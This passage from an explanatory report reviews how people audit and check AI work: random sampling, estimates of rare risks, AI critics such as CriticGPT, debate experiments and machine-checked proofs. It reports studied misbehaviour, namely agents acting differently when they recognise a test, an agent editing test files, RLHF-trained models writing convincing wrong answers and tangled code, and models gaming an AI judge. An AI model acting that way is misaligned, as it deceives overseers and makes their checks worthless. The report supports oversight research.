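| Behaviour that changes under testing | An agent follows the rules only when it recognises a test | Audit real work, and vary the signs of testing |
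| Changes in use | Customers start asking for legal advice | Repeat the audit and track types of request |

Harm can also build up across decisions that are each defensible. An AI system that screens job applicants might give a plausible reason for every rejection yet reject qualified women twice as often as equally qualified men. Reviewers can't notice this by looking at one application at a time, but they can by comparing rejection rates. Software can help people search many agent sessions at once. *Hodoscope* (2026) measures how much of a collection a reviewer must inspect before finding the first confirmed misbehaviour, such as an agent editing a test file. It counts only actions that are wrong by themselves, so a good result wouldn't show that the software can find harm built from harmless steps.

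Rare failures can matter a great deal at scale. A model that handles a million requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail about once a day, but a company that reviews 300 random outputs a day would expect to see a failure only once every nine years. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked AI models the same 313 harmful questions many times. One model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

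Angell and colleagues estimated such risks with less work by altering each model to give harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer counts for one hundredth. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely fails in the ways the original does. Small changes in a question's wording also shifted the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one question is a poor guide to the risk for a similar one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the riskiest questions in a small test to forecast the worst results across up to 1,000 times as many questions.

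These methods require someone to name the harmful behaviour first. For faults in ordinary work, engineers can list unusual conditions, such as a missing file or an expired password, and test each one.

If an AI system behaves differently when it recognises a test, a larger test only measures its test behaviour more precisely. A random audit of real work avoids this, provided the company picks the items after the work is done and the system can't predict which ones. The company can also run the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of testing, such as an invented company name, and one without. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the fault rate from 1% to 3%, it would need about 770 tasks in each version. Finding no difference would be only weak reassurance, because the system may have recognised both versions as tests.

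The overall fault rate can change even when the AI system doesn't. Suppose 0.5% of English answers and 5% of Thai answers are faulty. If Thai requests grow from 2% of the total to 20%, and the rest are in English, the overall rate rises from 0.6% to 1.4%. Separate rates would show that the system has not become worse in either language, and that the company should work on its Thai answers.

Pinterest repeats its sampling every day and alerts a member of staff when the weekly figure moves by more than a set amount. The AI that labels the sample can also cause such a change, so staff first have it relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts. If the labels are biased, staff remeasure the AI's error rates and correct the figures for the affected days.

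## Can people check work they could not have done themselves?

All these estimates depend on reviewers being able to recognise a fault when they see one. That assumption becomes harder to justify as AI systems write proofs, code and research plans that few reviewers could have produced.

Some work is much easier to check than to produce. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A reviewer who could not have written a program can still show that it is wrong with one input that gives a wrong result.

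Other work is about as hard to check as to do. Adding up the legs of a delivery route confirms its length, but confirming that no shorter route exists may mean solving the problem again. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, explains that most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, and few require an object that is hard to find but easy to check. Even when the answer is an object that can be checked, automatic checks can accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

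Checking gets harder still when the AI system has learned what reviewers accept.

### Answers trained to win approval

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long story, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

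The researchers trained the question-answering model with a reward based on ratings of this task and, separately, with one based on general chatbot ratings. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The table shows how training changed people's approval of the outputs and how often they caught wrong ones.

| Task | Change in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
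|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Reviewers didn't put in less effort either, since those judging programs spent slightly more time on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that reviewers struggled to read, so they relied on their own simple tests, which its wrong programs often passed.

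A later attempt to repeat the training casts doubt on how typical this is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, wasn't given the stories at all. The AI could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, only to sound correct. One of the original researchers replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either.

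When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only the general-reward setting and didn't repeat the human part. The programming task had a similar flaw, because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

The falls in the catch rate are still real. They show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and that careful, paid reviewers may not notice. But they don't establish that ordinary training has this effect, or how large it would be. A company that trains its AI on its own reviewers' verdicts should still remeasure their catch rate after each round of training.

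Three methods try to replace a judgement that needs an expert with a smaller one that doesn't.

| Method | What the machine does | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI critic | Points to a specific fault | Is this criticism right? |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue until they reach a point they can't agree on | Who is right about this point? |
| Machine-checked proof | Confirms every step | Does the formal statement say what we meant? |

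### AI critics

OpenAI tested the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), where people looked for flaws in AI-written summaries. Those who saw a model's criticisms reported more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, and took little extra time. Reviewers edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms they used, which may mean the criticisms were good or that people copied them.

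Two years later, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of CriticGPT on AI-written programs in which contractors had hidden subtle bugs. The contractors checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that the AI had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's review to a person's 63% of the time.

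One of CriticGPT's criticisms shows how it can help a reviewer. A program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether a file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer who had overlooked this can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir-old" begins with the same characters.

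CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. When asked for longer reviews, it caught more real bugs but also invented more. Contractors who edited its reviews removed some of the invented bugs and caught about as many real ones as it did alone. That is encouraging, but these contractors were programmers. A reviewer who can't follow the code has no good way to reject an invented bug unless the critic supplies something to test, such as an input that makes the program fail.

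McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the critic may have helped by picking suspicious answers, by explaining their faults, or both. Nobody independently confirmed that the faults were real, so some reviewers may simply have deferred to the critic.

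A person can also have an AI criticise the criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a criticism is easier than writing one, and that judging a criticism of a criticism is easier still. Its tests with people supported this when the effort spent was similar. But a chain of criticisms helps only if a person or model in it detects the fault, and if one model writes the whole chain, every criticism may miss the same faults.

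### Reviewing every code change at OpenAI

By late 2025, AI critics had moved from experiments into daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that a model reviews every code change inside OpenAI and that by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Unlike CriticGPT, the model can open the rest of the project and run the code, which helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms.

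The reviewer model commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself. Developers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures measure how useful developers found the comments, but not how many faults the reviewer model missed. Some developers may also have made a needless fix because that was quicker than disputing the comment.

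OpenAI deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. A comment is worth showing when this is positive:

P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would waste an hour if missed, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm takes another five. The model should show any comment with more than a 23% chance of being right. If the bug would waste ten hours, the threshold falls to 2.5%. A single threshold for all faults would therefore hide some uncertain but serious warnings. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms through written instructions, so a company could ask for more warnings on dangerous changes.

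Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer caught a large share of the known serious faults in a code change with a small fraction of the computing effort that went into writing it. The test included only faults that people had already confirmed, so it gives little evidence about faults that people can't recognise. When the researchers cut the reviewer's computing effort, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss its own mistakes. OpenAI watches for this and warns that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

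### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If an AI critic is wrong, there may be no one to contradict it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Recursive splitting narrows a dispute further. Suppose two systems give different totals for the same 1,024 payments. Each gives a subtotal for both halves of the list, and the subtotals must differ for at least one half. They then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds, one payment remains, and the judge only has to look at its invoice.

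This depends on an honest system working out which half is wrong, and sometimes it can't. In an example based on *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a dishonest system says that a huge number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. It splits the possible divisors into ranges and claims, for each range, that no number in it divides the huge number. Its opponent can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But nobody knows a fast way to find a divisor, so the opponent can't tell the judge which claim to examine. In the paper's remedy, the opponent estimates the probability that each claim is true, so it doesn't have to solve each one. The remedy is theoretical, and the experiments with human judges have used simpler debates.

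### Debates with human judges

In the earliest of these experiments, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, which did not help them (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either. These results fit the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, where showing people two opposed cases made no clear difference.

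Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had skilled human debaters argue about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) replaced the human debaters with AI systems and had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger AI model and little-known scientific topics, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief.

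All three compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges correct after a debate | Judges correct after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% (63.2% before) | 60.0% (61.4% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

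A persuasive adviser can talk a judge out of the right answer. In the COVID-19 experiment, about half of the judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong after the adviser argued against it. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which stronger AI advisers made judges less accurate. Having an opponent argue against the adviser gives the judge some protection.

However, the comparison makes debate look better than it would in practice, because real AI systems are usually right more than half the time. Accepting every answer from a system that is right on 90% of questions would give higher accuracy than any debate in the table. Debate is more attractive when nobody knows how often the system is right, or when the system may have an incentive to mislead.

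The 2026 result is also weaker than it looks. Guessing would have scored 50%, and the percentages imply about 92 judges, so the final accuracy of 57.6% could be chance. The judges had also started below 50%, so a debate could have raised their score just by making them doubt a false belief and guess. Combining the votes of several judges, with more weight for confident ones, gave 65.3% accuracy. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy.

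Judges' confidence was a useful sign of accuracy here, unlike in the code-review experiments. Among judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the pooled data. A company could accept only the confident verdicts, but it would have to find another way to settle nearly three-quarters of the disputes.

Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and a single adviser when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, perhaps because GPT-4 argued too poorly. With human debaters, judges made a third of their mistakes after stopping too early, and in 46% of mistakes the honest debater had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence. More skilled debaters should therefore help, if the added skill helps the honest side at least as much as the dishonest one.

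### When the better speaker wins

Several recent results cast doubt on that condition. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers changed how one side presented its case but not the facts of the story. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. Only 30% of participants could tell which side's style had changed. The researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debate may be less vulnerable.

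Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because each of the four stories always had the same order, and the stories where the honest side spoke second may have been harder. A company that uses debate can avoid this problem by showing each order to half its judges.

True claims may also have less of an advantage when AI systems do the arguing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems talking to one person at a time were equally persuasive for true and false claims when that person had little confidence in the answer. False claims did worse when the person was confident of the truth, but people who need help with expert work will often lack that confidence.

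Developers can also use debate to train models, usually with a weaker AI as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%.

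But this worked only when the critic had a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless someone restricts the players. Their judge was an AI, but people can prefer longer answers too, as the legal experiment suggested. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an analysis of four oversight games in which every method did worse as the system under oversight grew stronger, though debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability.

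### Machine-checked proof

A debate still ends with a person's opinion. For a machine-checked proof, mathematicians write the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software rejects any step that doesn't follow from the previous ones.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. For points in a plane, Erdős expected the number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. *Aleph Prover* describes how the company Logical Intelligence then used its own AI system to write the disproof in Lean. The company points out that nobody has to trust the AI system, because Lean checks its work.

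Someone still has to read the theorem. For this one, a reader would need to confirm several things:

- The points must all be different. If the statement allowed repeats, half the points could sit in one spot and the rest one unit away. That would give n²/4 pairs for n points and a worthless "disproof".
- The statement must count each pair once and use ordinary distance.
- The result must hold for larger and larger sets of points, because one surprising arrangement of 50 points would prove nothing about growth.
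- "Slightly faster" must have the meaning that mathematicians gave it.

These checks need some mathematics, but far less than the proof does. They also suit bounded review because each is a narrow question about a short text.

Mistakes happen at this stage. In late 2025, an AI system proved the formal statement of another Erdős problem. The proof was valid, but a small difference in wording had made the statement much easier to prove than the version mathematicians considered open. In a 2026 case, AI models wrote a guide for part of a formal proof, and the guide described a standard construction wrongly. The mathematician who read it through didn't notice the mistake, which was discovered when an AI tool found a counterexample to one of the claims.

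Epoch AI had to guard against such mistakes when it built a test from 68 formal conjectures. Epoch AI says it took 50 from a public library and used software to translate the other 18 into Lean, and that the mathematician Thomas Bloom then reviewed each translation. A model passes by proving or disproving the conjecture, and a separate program checks the proof. Bloom's review took expert knowledge, so it doesn't show that a non-expert could check the translations.

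For software, the formal statement can be harder to get right than the code. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule "the output must be in order." The rule must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study missed about half of the incorrect statements of this kind.

The checking software can have faults too. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that made it accept a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and that a later version fixes it. Anthropic's real formal proof of the theorem is 13 million lines, too long for anyone to catch a checker's mistake by reading it. Important proofs should go through more than one checker, and should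 be rechecked with the corrected version whenever someone finds a bug.

### Work that resists all three

Suppose the bicycle-lock company asks an AI system whether its German business will be profitable in ten years. A critic can find a wrong tax rate, and a debate can expose a weak assumption about competitors. But the two sides may still disagree about how German cyclists will behave in 2036, and the judge can't settle that by consulting a document. Debates about forecasts and long-term strategies often end in disagreements of this kind.

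Some disputes, such as whether a new drug harms the liver, depend on the result of an experiment that nobody has run. A formal proof can show that a conclusion follows from a model of the body, but not that the model is right. The experiment may settle the question, but it can take years.

In other cases, judging the last point in dispute also takes expertise. Two AI systems might agree on every fact about a research proposal but disagree about whether its main idea is promising. A judge without experience in the field can only choose the more persuasive side. The same problem arises with much legal strategy, and with whether a large program's design will still be easy to change in five years.

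Claims that something is absent are also difficult to check. If an AI system reports that a million lines of code contain no hidden way in for an attacker, a critic who finds nothing may have missed one. A debate can't narrow the dispute if the honest side has nothing to point to. A proof could settle the question, but only if someone first writes down everything that would count as a way in.

Finally, a fault may be spread across an output. McAleese and colleagues tested short programs, and they warn that real bugs can span many lines and be hard to explain. Similarly, an AI-written plan could fail because it rests on 50 assumptions that are each slightly optimistic. If a critic objected to any one of them, a reviewer might reasonably dismiss the objection as too small to matter.
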